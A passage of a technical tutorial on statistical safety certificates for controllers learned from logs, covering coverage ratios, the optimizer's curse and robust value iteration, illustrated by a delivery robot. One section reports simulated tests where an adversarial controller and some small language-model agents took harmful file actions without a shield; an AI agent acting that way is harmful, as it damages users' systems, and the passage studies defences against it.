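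Setting a deadline for each attempt can also make a task with no time limit manageable during learning. In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2025) reset the system if it hasn't reached the goal or an unsafe state by the deadline. Assuming p_min is known, they prove that the total loss in success probability over K attempts grows roughly with √K, so the average loss approaches zero. This guarantee averages over all the controllers tried during learning, but a certificate has to hold for one particular controller.

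### One property or every property

The conditioning theorem shows how a single learned model can be accurate for every set of target states at once. A finite model has finitely many such sets, so we can use the largest value of ℓ/Cond over all of them. If the support is known, this also covers every path formula in computation tree logic (CTL), a language for properties such as "from here, some path leads back to safety". Each formula reduces to reaching one set of states while staying within another.

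No finite amount of data can do the same for all formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes whole runs and can specify events at particular steps. Suppose a state sends the run left or right with equal probability, and the learned model gives left a probability of 0.51. Consider the property that at least 20,200 of the first 40,000 choices go left. The true system satisfies it with probability about 0.02, and the learned model with probability about 0.98. LTL can express this property by listing every sequence of choices that satisfies it, though the list is enormous. If the learned model's error were smaller, a longer sequence of choices would give the same result.

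An engineer who specifies one formula can still obtain a certificate for it. The example works only because the formula depends on the error in the learned model. Translating the formula into a reachability problem would also require counting the choices. The outcome would stay undecided for thousands of steps, so the error bound would be correspondingly large.

### Relative errors

In the example with two rare exits, the total variation bound overstates the error from ordinary sampling. With 96,000 visits, the error radius for three next states is about 0.005 at 95% confidence, which allows the reachability probability to be wrong by 0.25. But the logs would contain around 960 uses of each exit, and the learned probability, which is the share of exits that led to B, would have a standard deviation of only about 0.011. The bound is loose because total variation distance measures absolute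 errors in the exit probabilities, while the reachability probability depends on their ratio.

Suppose instead that every learned transition probability lies between 1/f and f times the true value. The probability of a path with t transitions can then be wrong by a factor of fᵗ, as in Kearns and Singh's argument about whole paths. The reachability probability is much more stable, because errors in loops largely cancel.

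This follows from a classical formula for Markov chains. We choose one outgoing transition for each undecided state, so that following the chosen transitions from any state leads to a decided one, and multiply their probabilities. V is the sum of these products over the choices in which s₀ leads to B, divided by the sum over all such choices. With n undecided states, each product has n factors, so the numerator and the denominator can each be wrong by at most a factor of fⁿ. The reachability probability is therefore correct up to a factor of f²ⁿ, however long the runs are.

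With two rare exits, n is 1 and the formula reduces to the probability of the first exit divided by the sum of both. If the exits are equally likely and each estimate is correct to within a factor of 1.1, the learned reachability probability is between 0.45 and 0.55, whether each exit has a probability of 0.01 or one in a billion. A relative bound is also useful for very unlikely failures because it still gives the order of magnitude of their probability, while an absolute error bound of 0.001 is too coarse for a failure probability of one in a million.

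Zhang, Ji and Du (2022), in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, prove a more general result for controllers that always take the same action in the same state. For any horizon and any non-negative rewards, the controller's value changes by at most a factor of f⁴ˢ, where S is the number of states. They change the transition probabilities of one state-action pair at a time and combine the effects. Both bounds depend only on the number of states and can be pessimistic. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) considers relative errors in a chain's long-run distribution and points out that this distribution is often extremely sensitive to some transitions and insensitive to others.

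### Sample sizes that do not depend on the horizon

Li, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar cancellation to show that the number of runs needed to learn a good controller need not grow with H. Like Ren and colleagues, they assume a total reward of at most 1 per run. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, and their probabilities are estimated from 10,000 samples as 0.505 and 0.495. On a path where each outcome occurs 5,000 times, the overestimate multiplies the path's probability by about 4 × 10²¹. The underestimate almost cancels this, and the learned probability of the whole path is 0.61 times the true one.

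Most paths contain each outcome about as often as expected, so similar cancellation keeps their learned probabilities within a constant factor of the true ones. The remaining paths are unlikely enough to ignore. Li, Wang and Yang also ignore paths with transitions whose probability is far below 1/H, because such transitions rarely occur within H steps.

Their algorithm needs about (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ runs to find a controller within ε of the best, where A is the number of actions. It can also estimate the value of any other controller to within ε from the same runs. If the learner can sample any state-action pair directly, about S⁶A⁴/ε³ batches of H samples are enough. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number of ordinary runs needed to about S⁹A³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors that don't involve H.

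As in Ren and colleagues' result, each run or batch contains H transitions, so the total amount of data grows with the horizon. The number of runs also rises steeply with the other quantities. For ten states, four actions and ε = 0.1, S⁹A³/ε² is about 6 trillion runs. In an earlier method, the requirement grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, and its leading factor of SA/ε² + S²A/ε is 8,000 for the same problem. Removing the last logarithm of the horizon therefore answers a theoretical question but doesn't yet save data. Both groups also let the algorithm choose how to explore, which an engineer with a fixed log can't do.

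Estimating the probability of a rare transition to a given relative accuracy takes many visits to its state, because the accuracy depends on how often the transition itself occurs. Accuracy within about 10% at 95% confidence takes around 400 occurrences, which means 400,000 visits for a transition with a probability of 0.001 and 400 million for one with a probability of one in a million. Guaranteeing the result for the whole task takes even more data. With 100 undecided states, the factor f²ⁿ stays below 1.1 only if every transition probability is accurate to within about 0.05%, which takes some 17 million occurrences of each transition.

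Zhang and colleagues therefore treat rare transitions separately. If a transition has occurred fewer than 256 · S² · ln(1/δ) times (about 77,000 for ten states and δ = 0.05), their algorithm redirects it to an artificial end state. The relative bound then applies to the remaining transitions, and the algorithm checks how likely a run is to reach the artificial state.

An engineer could use the same idea in a safety certificate by redirecting rare transitions to the unsafe set. This can only increase the probability of reaching that set, so it gives a valid upper bound. The bound is tight if the new controller seldom uses those transitions, but uninformative if they are the only exits. In the example with two exits, redirecting both would raise the bound to 1. In corridor S, the logs contain no crashes, so they don't limit the relative error of the crash probability, and the engineer has to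 use the absolute radius of 0.043 instead.

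## Why rarely visited states dominate the error

The 100 legs in corridor S make up only 1% of the logs, but the always-S controller depends on them for its whole mission. We can see what this mismatch costs by inserting Hoeffding's radius, √(L/(2n)), into the visit-weighted bound. If the logarithm L is the same for every pair, the bound becomes

|V̂ − V| ≤ √(L/2) · Σ d̂(s, a) / √n(s, a).

Each state-action pair contributes to the error in proportion to the new controller's expected visits to it divided by the square root of its number of logged visits. The logged visits come from the logging policy, so the new controller can easily make many visits to a pair that has few logged ones. Suppose the controller visits each of 101 states once per run. If one state has 100 logged visits and the others have a million each, that one state contributes as much error as the other 100 combined.

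For the ten-leg mission, the contributions are as follows.

| Controller | Contribution of M | Contribution of S | Error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always M | 0.142 | 0 | 0.142 |
| Always S | 0 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| Logging policy | 0.141 | 0.014 | 0.155 |

The bound for always-S is about ten times the bound for always-M, because M has 99 times as many logged legs and the radius shrinks with the square root of the number of legs. S would need 9,900 logged legs to have the same radius as M. The logging policy chooses S on one leg in a hundred, so this would take about 990,000 logged legs in total. If staff could send the robot into S on purpose, 9,800 more legs would be enough.

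Clopper-Pearson intervals reduce the number of legs needed as long as S has no crashes. About 1,750 crash-free legs in S would match M's Clopper-Pearson radius of 0.0025. Under the logging policy, collecting that many would still take about 175,000 legs in total.

### The coverage ratio

The coverage ratio of a state-action pair is C = d/μ, where d is the new controller's expected number of visits to the pair and μ is the logging policy's, for runs of the same length. In a ten-leg mission, always-S uses S ten times and the logging policy uses it about 0.1 times on average, so the ratio is about 100. For always-M, the ratio at M is about 1. The concentrability coefficient, C*, is the largest ratio over all pairs that the controller uses. It is infinite if the controller takes an action that the logging policy never takes.

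In K logged runs, a pair has about Kμ visits. Yin and Wang show that if the logging policy reaches a state and takes a given action there at a given step with probability p, the count for that step over K runs falls below half its expected value Kp with probability at most e^(−Kp/8). This bound is about four in a million for an expected count of 100, but 0.54 for an expected count of 5, which guarantees very little. The coverage ratio is therefore useful for planning how much to log, but once the logs exist, the engineer should use the actual counts.

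To get a bound for the whole task, we replace n by Kμ and ignore the small difference between d and d̂. Each term d/√(Kμ) then equals √d · √C / √K. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a sum of products is at most the square root of the sum of the first factors' squares times the same expression for the second factors. The values of d add up to at most H, so

|V̂ − V| ≤ √(L/2) · √(H · ΣC / K) ≤ √(L/2) · √(H · N · C* / K),

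where N is the number of pairs the controller uses. Doubling the largest coverage ratio doubles the number of runs needed for the same guarantee. The middle expression is often much smaller than the last one, because a single badly covered pair raises C* for all N pairs but enters the sum only once.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, find a similar dependence when an algorithm chooses a controller from logs. They define C* for the best controller and measure loss as how far the chosen controller falls short of it. With S states and N logged transitions, their pessimistic planning method has a loss of order √(S · C*/N), ignoring logarithms and the horizon. They also prove that every method has a worst-case loss of at least order √(S · (C* − 1)/N) + S/N. The dependence on coverage is unavoidable unless C* is close to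 1, meaning that the logs come almost entirely from the best controller.

The number of states matters less if the engineer fixed the controller before seeing the logs, because errors at different pairs then partly cancel. For this case, Yin and Wang list a typical error of

√( Σ d² · Var / (Kμ) ),

to leading order, where Var is the variance of V at the next state. They also cite a matching lower bound. In this formula the contributions add up as squares, so in the example with 101 states, if all the variances are equal, the badly covered state contributes 100 times as much as the other 100 together.

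Since d²/μ = d · C, and the variances weighted by expected visits add up to V(1 − V), the typical error is at most

√( C* · V(1 − V) / K ).

Without C*, this would be the standard deviation of the success rate in K runs of the new controller. To leading order, K logged runs therefore estimate the success rate at least as accurately as K/C* runs of the new controller would. The robot's 10,000 legs correspond to about 1,000 missions of ten legs, so for always-S they are equivalent to about ten missions. This agrees with a direct count, since the log contains 100 legs in S, the same number that ten always-S missions would supply.

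### Checking the logging policy itself

If the controller being evaluated is the logging policy, the coverage ratio is 1 everywhere. Each pair then contributes √(d/K) to the bound, up to the constant, so rarer pairs contribute less. In the table above, S adds only 0.014 to the logging policy's bound. The radius of S is ten times that of M, but the logging policy visits S about a hundred times less often.

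The Cauchy-Schwarz bound still grows with the number of pairs, even when C* = 1. For failure rates, this growth comes from the analysis, and the actual error does not grow this way. *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains* (Bazille et al., 2020), which also proves the conditioning theorem described earlier, analyzes the probability that a system fails before it returns to its initial state. It divides the logs into traces that each start in the initial state and end with a return or a failure. The Markov chain learned from these traces has a failure probability exactly equal to the fraction of traces that ended in failure, which is the plain Monte Carlo estimate and needs no model.

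In the robot example, each leg is a trace. Under the logging policy, the learned model gives a crash probability per leg of 0.99 · 0.01 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.0099, which matches the 99 crashes in 10,000 logged legs.

Bazille and colleagues prove the equality by constructing a second set of traces with the same transition frequencies, but a shorter argument uses only counting. In a complete trace, the system leaves every intermediate state as often as it enters it. The number of visits to an intermediate state s′ is therefore Σ n(s) · P̂(s′ | s), summed over the states that lead to it. Dividing by the number of traces gives the linear equations for the expected visits in the learned chain. These equations have only one solution because every observed state leads to an end, so the average visits in the logs equal the expected visits in the learned chain. The same holds for arrivals at the failure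 state, whose expected number is the failure probability.

As a result, errors in rarely visited states cannot add up to more than the Monte Carlo error. About 38,000 traces are enough to estimate any failure rate to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, regardless of the number of states. Bazille and colleagues list this sample size for a benchmark with 1.7 quadrillion states. The traces can visit only a tiny fraction of those states.

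The equality holds only if the controller stays the same. A new controller changes how often the system takes each action, so the logged visit counts no longer solve the equations for expected visits under the new controller. An estimate that hardly affected the old failure rate can then determine the new one.

An experiment with a repair system shows how much more sampling rare states need when their estimates matter. The system has nine components of three types that fail and get repaired, and its model has 64 states. Bazille and colleagues first learned a chain that was accurate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, for the probability that all nine components fail before the system returns to its initial state. They then required the same accuracy for every property in computation tree logic. These properties include what happens after all nine components have failed, so the algorithm had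 to observe that rare state many times.

| Model | States | Observed transitions, failure rate only | Observed transitions, all properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair system | 64 | 1,386 | 1,872,863 |
| Uniform transitions | 30 | 2,753 | 8,404 |
| Uniform transitions | 200 | 18,335 | 79,823 |

Learning all properties of the repair system took about 1,350 times as much data as learning its failure rate. For the other four systems in the experiment, the factor was between 3 and 8. The 200-state model has more than three times as many states as the repair system but needed less than a twentieth of the data, so size doesn't explain the difference. In the 200-state model, each state leads to every state with equal probability, so no state is rarely visited.

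The figure for the repair system with all properties comes from a single run, whereas the others in the table are averages over 100 runs. It may be too low for a full guarantee, because the stopping rule limits each transition's error separately. Even so, the experiment is a good model for a change of controller, because a new controller that steers the system towards the state with nine failures would need the same estimates that made the second task so demanding.

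### How rarity compounds

Coverage ratios can grow exponentially with the length of a task. Suppose a state lies behind 20 branches, and the logging policy takes the needed branch half the time at each one. It reaches the state on average once in 2²⁰ runs, or about once in a million. A new controller that always takes the needed branch reaches the state on every run, so the coverage ratio is also about a million. The logs would need about 105 million runs to include 100 visits to the state, the same number as for corridor S.

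Small differences between controllers matter much less. If the logging policy took each needed branch 90% of the time, it would reach the state once in about eight runs. Methods that reweight whole logged runs also have trouble with long sequences of branches, since each branch multiplies a run's weight.

*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that this exponential data requirement can be unavoidable if the engineer must choose the logging policy in advance. With S states, A actions and runs of H steps, finding a controller within ε of the best can take on the order of A^min(S−1, H)/ε² runs, even under the best such logging policy. The same number is also sufficient.

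A combination lock illustrates the exponent. In each state, one action leads to the next state and every other action ends the run. Without knowing the right actions, the engineer can do no better than choose at random, so the run continues with probability 1/A at each step. The lock can have at most S − 1 steps before it runs out of new states, and at most H before the run ends. The factor 1/ε² comes from estimating a success probability at the end of the lock.

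Passive data collection needs so many runs because the logging policy cannot adapt to earlier results. In a two-action lock with 20 branches and deterministic transitions, a learner that remembers the wrong actions gets through in at most 21 runs, because each failed run reveals the correct action at one more branch. By contrast, *The Curse of Passive Data Collection* notes that passive and active data collection are similarly effective for problems with a single decision.

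He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, measure the benefit of active exploration in systems where two players act simultaneously. Their algorithm directs both players towards state-action pairs that have had too few visits. The number of runs it needs is inversely proportional to the probability of reaching the hardest pair, even with the best exploration strategy. In a benchmark designed to make exploration difficult, targeted exploration needed 43 million samples and uniformly random actions needed 730 million, with the same stopping rule. In a traffic-merging benchmark, they needed 6.9 million and 7.0 million. Random actions can therefore work almost as well as targeted exploration when all the important states are easy to reach.

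Large state spaces cause a similar multiplication within a single state. Suppose a state consists of ten independent variables, and the new controller produces a certain value of each twice as often as the logging policy. It then produces the combination of all ten values 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as often. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (Uehara and Sun, 2021) shows that a known structure can avoid this growth. If the next value of each variable depends on only a few others, an algorithm can estimate each relationship separately, and only the individual coverage ratios matter. In the example, the ratio could be as low as 2. This works only if the structure is correct, because omitting a dependence would bias the estimates in the same way as omitting part of the state.

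### States the logs never visited

A pair that never appears in the logs has no useful estimate, so its error radius is 1. In the visit-weighted bound, it contributes its expected number of visits, which can be much greater than 1. We can tighten the bound by counting each run at most once, when it first takes such a pair, and treating the rest of that run as unknown.

The engineer divides the pairs into known and unknown ones and stops every run when the controller first takes an unknown pair. The learned model then gives two probabilities. One is the probability v̂ that the run reaches B without taking an unknown pair. The other is the probability û that it takes an unknown pair before reaching B. Let w be the sum of d̂ · e over the known pairs, counting visits only until the run stops. Then

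v̂ − w ≤ V ≤ v̂ + û + w.

For the lower limit, we assume that the run never reaches B after taking an unknown pair, and for the upper limit, that it always does. Both limits follow from applying the simulation lemma to the shortened runs, first with B as the target and then with B and the unknown pairs together. The radii of the known pairs already account for the possibility that the true system enters unknown pairs more often than the learned model predicts.

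Suppose 10 of the 9,900 logged legs in M ended at a loading bay instead of the junction, and staff carried the robot back each time, so the logs contain no actions taken at the bay. Over ten legs, the always-M controller reaches the bay with probability about 0.01. The upper limit on the crash probability therefore rises by only about 0.01, even if every action at the bay leads to a crash.

The engineer can also treat a pair with a few visits as unknown, and can try several divisions into known and unknown pairs after seeing the logs. The confidence level stays the same because all the radii hold at once, so each division gives a valid certificate. If a controller used S exactly once per mission, S would add 0.148 to the bound as a known pair but 1 as an unknown pair. For always-S, it adds 1.48 as a known pair and 1 as an unknown pair, so neither choice gives a useful bound with Hoeffding's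 radius.

Exploration algorithms also separate known pairs from unknown ones, but they try to reach the unknown pairs. The algorithm of He and Parker sends every unknown pair to an absorbing state and looks for the strategy with the highest guaranteed probability of reaching that state, since this strategy collects the missing data fastest. For a certificate, we want this probability to be small.

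Yin and Wang apply the idea to rewards. They send state-action pairs with no data to an absorbing state that gives no reward, and count the expected number of steps spent there as part of the possible loss. This part can be as large as H, and more runs under the same logging policy do not remove it. In a reachability problem, the corresponding term, û, is at most 1.

### Two models that produce the same logs

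No statistical method can eliminate the uncertainty from unvisited state-action pairs. Two systems can be identical except that one action in one state leads to a crash in the first and to a safe end of the mission in the second. If the logging policy never takes that action, every possible log has the same probability in both systems.

Any method that uses only the logs must therefore behave identically in both cases. If the new controller takes the action with probability q, its crash probability differs by q between the two systems, so a single estimate must be wrong by at least q/2 in one of them. A two-sided certificate with confidence 1 − δ must contain both crash probabilities with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and its width is then at least q. The known/unknown split has the same width if the estimates for all other pairs are exact, so no method can improve on its treatment of the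 missing action without further assumptions.

Estimates improve only gradually with more visits. Suppose the unknown action leads to the goal with probability 0.50 in one system and 0.55 in the other, and the logs contain 100 uses of it. The expected number of successes is 50 in one system and 55 in the other, but the standard deviation is also about 5, so even the best test would confuse the two systems about 31% of the time. If the probabilities differed by half as much, the same reliability would require four times as many visits. This limit applies to every method of estimating the action's outcome and is the source of the factor 1/√n.

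### When a rare state does little harm

A state that is rare in the logs adds little to the error if the new controller also seldom reaches it. A state-action pair that the controller takes once in 10,000 runs contributes at most 0.0001, even if its radius is 1. The engineer can therefore ignore most of a large model, including many states that never appear in the logs.

A rarely visited state can also contribute little error if all its next states have similar probabilities of reaching B, which also makes its condition number small. The error on each visit is at most the error radius times the difference between the largest and smallest V among the possible next states.

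For example, suppose the robot occasionally takes an elevator that stops at one of two floors. The logs contain only 100 trips, so the radius for the floor is 0.148. If the rest of the mission fails with probability 0.10 from one floor and 0.12 from the other, the error on each trip is at most 0.148 · 0.02, or about 0.003. The always-S controller's error isn't kept small in this way, because a leg in S leads either to a crash, where V = 1, or back to J, where V is small if S is safe.

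Such a pair adds little to the leading term of Yin and Wang's variance-based bound, however poorly the logs cover it, but the lower-order terms still require some data.

A certificate also needs evidence that the outcomes are similar in the true system. The engineer can calculate upper and lower limits on V at each next state, working backwards from the last step, and use the largest difference those limits allow. An unlisted outcome would invalidate this calculation. If the elevator could also get stuck and end the mission in failure, V would be 1 for that outcome, and the error could be almost 0.148 times the full range of V.

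### Covering one controller, including its first steps

A certificate concerns one controller, so the logs need to cover only the pairs that this controller uses. Researchers call this partial coverage. Full coverage requires a limited coverage ratio for every controller, and that limit can be high even if the logs visit every pair equally often. In a model with 10,000 pairs, each pair would then receive one visit in 10,000, so a controller that spent its whole run at one pair would have a ratio of 10,000.

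The partial coverage condition can fail during the search for a safe controller even if the final controller satisfies it. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, study algorithms that seek high reward subject to safety limits. Many of these algorithms repeatedly adjust a penalty for unsafe behaviour based on how unsafe the current controller appears. The intermediate controllers may visit states that the logs hardly cover, so the penalties depend on unreliable estimates.

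Ko and colleagues avoid these evaluations by optimizing how often the controller should visit each pair relative to the logs. If the logs cover an optimal controller, the number of samples needed to come within ε of the best reward and the safety limits grows like 1/ε². The result also assumes a known upper bound on the optimal controller's concentrability coefficient and suitable functions for representing the solution. Because the returned controller may slightly violate the safety limits, an engineer would still need to certify it separately.

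For systems that run indefinitely, a natural way to measure coverage is to compare the long-run fraction of time each controller spends in each state. This measure gives no weight to transient states, which a run eventually leaves forever. *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (Zurek, Zamir and Chen, 2025) shows that an algorithm can then fail to find a good controller, even with an arbitrarily large amount of data from the states where the best controller spends its time in the long run.

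Their example has a good state with a reward of 1 per step and a bad state with no reward. Each state has a "stay" action and a "leave" action. Leaving succeeds with probability 1/m in the good state and 1/T in the bad state, where m can be much larger than T. The best controller stays in the good state and leaves the bad one, so in the long run it spends all its time in the good state.

Suppose the logs contain m samples of each action in the good state and T samples of each action in the bad state. With probability about 0.14, "leave" never succeeds from either state in the logs, so it looks the same as "stay" in both. An algorithm might then choose to leave the good state and stay in the bad one. That controller earns an average reward of 0 instead of 1. Raising m does not solve the problem, because the missing information is how to get back from the bad state.

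Transient states need only a limited amount of extra data, however. Zurek and colleagues define a hitting radius T, which is the longest expected time the best controller needs to reach a suitably chosen central state. About T² samples of the best controller's action in each transient state are enough, up to logarithmic factors. With that data, the loss in average reward shrinks like 1/√m as the size m of the rest of the data set grows. They also prove that a number of samples proportional to T can be too few, so the requirement lies between T and T².

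The difference between expected visits per run and long-run fraction of time is especially important for reachability without a time limit. If every run eventually reaches a decided state, all the undecided states are transient, and the controller's long-run fraction of time in them is zero, even though they are the only states where errors matter. Coverage ratios for such tasks therefore have to compare expected visits per run. The logs also have to contain many separate runs, because a single long recording may pass through the undecided states once and then stay where the outcome no longer changes.

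## What synthesis adds: optimizing over uncertain estimates

The safest controller an optimizer finds in the learned model sends the delivery robot through corridor S, whose estimated crash probability is 0. S is also the corridor with the least data. The two are connected because a corridor with few logged legs can easily have no recorded crashes by luck, and the optimizer selects for low estimated crash probability.

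Suppose the building has 20 side corridors, each with 100 logged legs and a true crash probability of 0.02 per leg, twice that of M. The probability that a given side corridor has no logged crashes is 0.13, but the probability that at least one of the 20 has none is 0.94. In that case, the optimizer picks a corridor with no logged crashes and predicts a crash probability of zero for the mission, although the true probability over ten legs is 0.18. With 9,900 logged legs per side corridor, an estimate as low as M's would be about seven standard deviations below the true value, so the optimizer would almost never make this mistake.

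This effect is called the optimizer's curse. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives it from the inequality E[max Xₐ] ≥ max E[Xₐ], where the Xₐ are the estimated values of the actions. Even if each estimate is correct on average, the highest one is too high on average. In its example, an agent can stop with a reward of 0 or enter a state with many actions, each with an average reward of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Entering is worse, but at least one of the noisy estimates is likely to be positive, which can make entering look better. An overestimate in one state can therefore lead the planner to choose a worse action in an earlier state.

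Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that the loss can be large even if the logs come mostly from the best action. For any log size of at least 500 samples, they construct a one-step problem in which each sample uses the best action with probability at least 0.91. Picking the action with the highest observed average still loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. This typically happens when an inferior action was sampled only once and happened to succeed.

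Selection doesn't always lead to a bad controller. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) points out that the loss is greatest when the true difference between two actions is about the size of the estimation error. If the difference is much larger, the planner rarely picks the worse action, and if it is much smaller, picking the worse action does little harm. The predicted probability can be wrong even when the choice is harmless. If all 20 side corridors were exactly as safe as M, every choice would be equally good, but the learned model would almost always predict a crash probability of 0 instead of 0.096.

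### Intervals that cover every controller

A confidence interval for one fixed controller can also fail after selection. If the engineer chooses a corridor in advance, 100 clean legs give a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval with an upper limit of 0.036. Suppose the true crash probability is 0.037 in all 20 side corridors. Any given corridor has a clean record, and so an interval that excludes the true value, about 2% of the time. But the optimizer picks a clean corridor whenever there is one, so the interval for its choice is wrong 37% of the time.

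Splitting the error budget over all 21 corridors raises the limit for a clean side corridor to 0.065 and keeps the probability that at least one interval is wrong to at most 5%. Whether all the intervals are correct depends only on the logs. If all the intervals are correct, the bounds calculated from them hold for every controller, however the engineer found it.

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) applies this to software agents that use a language model to choose actions such as deleting a file. Developers replace these models every few months, so a certificate for one model would soon be out of date. Baheri and Wei describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts and use the logs to build a shield, which is a list of permitted actions for each state. With probability at least 1 − δ, their limit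 on the risk of harm holds for every controller that takes only permitted actions, even one that randomises or remembers the entire run. The engineer can use the same logs to choose the shield and to certify it.

A test in a simulated file system used logs from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never took a harmful route. A shield that treated the learned model as exact certified a risk of 0 and forbade nothing, and an adversarial controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. A certificate for the scripted agent alone also gave a risk of 0 and offered no protection against the adversary. The shield based on joint intervals forbade 4.2% of the state-action pairs, and the adversary never caused harm.

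Baheri and Wei then used the shield with small language models, without collecting new logs. Some controllers had unsafe outcomes in as many as 84.7% of runs without the shield. Seven controllers, including the scripted agent, had none in a total of 1,050 shielded runs.

The guarantee covers any choice of controller, but it assumes that the state description is correct and that the engineer chose it independently of the logs. If the description omits something that can change the next-state distribution by a total variation distance of up to τ, the bound rises by at most Hτ. An engineer may detect such an omission from the logs but can't use them to rule one out. Correcting the description after looking at the logs violates the independence assumption, so Baheri and Wei recommend separate logs for development and certification.

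Instead of using joint intervals, the engineer could also choose a corridor with half of the data, then test only that corridor with the other half and apply the whole error budget to that test. With 50 clean legs in the second half, the upper limit is 0.071, compared with 0.043 from joint intervals for two corridors and 0.065 for 21. In this example, splitting the data gives a tighter limit only if there are more than 40 corridors.

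### Twice the error

The joint bounds also limit how much worse the chosen controller can be than the best one. Let V(π) be the probability that controller π succeeds, here by finishing the mission without a crash, and let V̂(π) be its value in the learned model. Suppose the two differ by at most w for every controller. If π̂ has the highest V̂ and π* has the highest V, then

V(π*) ≤ V̂(π*) + w ≤ V̂(π̂) + w ≤ V(π̂) + 2w.

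The first and last steps use the error bound, and the middle step holds because π̂ has the highest estimate. The chosen controller's success probability is therefore at most 2w below the best controller's.

If each controller has its own error bound w(π), the loss is at most w(π*) + w(π̂) by the same argument. With Clopper-Pearson intervals, this limit is 0.024 + 0.35 ≈ 0.37 if always-M is the best controller and the optimizer picks always-S. Almost all of the limit comes from the chosen controller's error bound, and the optimizer tends to pick controllers with large errors.

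A pessimistic planner chooses the controller with the highest lower limit, V̂(π) − w(π), instead. This gives

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − w(π̂) ≥ V̂(π*) − w(π*) ≥ V(π*) − 2w(π*).

When the planner picks the controller with the highest lower limit on success, the bound on its loss depends only on the estimation error for the best controller. For the robot, the lower limits are 0.88 for always-M and 0.65 for always-S, so the planner picks M. If M really is the better corridor, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.05. However, the planner can miss a better controller that has little data. Even if S never crashed, the planner would still use M, with a crash probability of about 0.1.

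### Robust value iteration

Comparing the lower bounds of all controllers one by one is impractical in a large model. Robust value iteration instead constructs a pessimistic controller and its certificate together. It works backwards from the last step on an interval MDP, using the worst-case probabilities within the intervals.

Let U(s, h) be the upper limit on the probability of reaching the unsafe set B from state s within h steps. It is 1 for states in B and starts at 0 elsewhere. For each further step and each action in a state outside B, the algorithm does the following:

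1. Sort the possible next states by their current U, with the most dangerous first.
2. Give each next state the lower limit of its probability interval.
3. Distribute the remaining probability in sorted order, filling each interval to its upper limit before moving to the next state.
4. Average the U values of the next states with these probabilities.

The planner takes the action with the lowest average, and that average becomes the new U(s, h). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes the procedure for a controller that maximizes reward, so that version puts the next states with the lowest values first.

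Suppose a leg can end in a crash with probability 0 to 0.04, at a loading bay with probability 0.05 to 0.15, or at the junction with probability 0.85 to 0.95. The current U values are 1, 0.3 and 0.1. The lower limits add up to 0.90, which leaves 0.10 to distribute. The crash state gets 0.04 and the bay gets the remaining 0.06, so the probabilities are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.85. Their average U is 0.158. The crash and the bay can't both have their upper limits, because the probabilities would then add up to at least 1.04.

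The worst case is just as easy to find when the error radius applies to the whole distribution. To find it, Baheri and Wei move up to e of the probability from the safest next states to the most dangerous ones.

In the two-corridor example, each leg has only two outcomes, so the worst case is always the highest crash probability in the interval. With Hoeffding's interval for M, the recursion is U(J, h) = 0.0249 + 0.9751 · U(J, h − 1), which gives 0.025 for one leg, 0.049 for two and 0.22 for ten. For S, the ten-leg bound is 0.80. Clopper-Pearson intervals lower the ten-leg bounds to 0.12 for M and 0.35 for S. The robust planner picks M with either type of interval.

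Using the most favourable probabilities instead gives a lower limit on the crash probability. For always-M with Clopper-Pearson intervals, that limit is 0.076, so the mission's crash probability lies between 0.076 and 0.118. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a software package that calculates both pessimistic and optimistic limits, for finite and infinite horizons.

Two actions can have the same worst case even if one is usually better. If a third corridor were known to have a crash probability of exactly 0.0249, it would tie with M under Hoeffding's interval, although M may be much safer. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) finds that PRISM, a widely used model checker, ignores this difference when it breaks ties. Rerunning value iteration over only the tied controllers, with the most favourable probabilities, resolves many of these ties and less than doubles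 the running time.

The planner can also return every action compatible with a required success probability. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) chooses the largest such set by solving an optimization problem. In its example, a robot can try to reach its goal with one fast move or two medium ones. The fast move has an estimated success probability of 0.78. If the robot must reach the goal with probability at least 0.65, only the fast move qualifies when every interval has a radius of 0.1, but both options qualify when the radius is 0.05. More data can therefore allow more actions to be certified even if the estimates stay the same.

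### Comparison with the closed-form bounds

For a fixed controller, the upper bound from robust value iteration is at least as tight as the closed-form bounds built from the same intervals. The distributions that the iteration selects define a system P′ whose transition probabilities may change from step to step, and U is the exact probability of reaching B in that system. Let e(s, a) be the largest total variation distance between the observed frequencies and any distribution that the intervals allow. Then P′ is within e(s, a) of the learned model at every state-action pair (s, a).

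The simulation lemma replaces one model with another one step at a time, so it also applies when one of them changes over time. It therefore bounds U − V̂ by the sum of expected visits times error radii. The overlap argument likewise bounds this difference by 1 − (1 − e)^H. If the intervals are correct, the real system is among those that nature can choose, so its reachability probability is at most U.

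| Controller and intervals | Visit-weighted bound | Overlap bound | Robust value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always M, Hoeffding | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Always M, Clopper-Pearson | 0.120 | 0.120 | 0.118 |
| Always S, Hoeffding | 1.48 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always S, Clopper-Pearson | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

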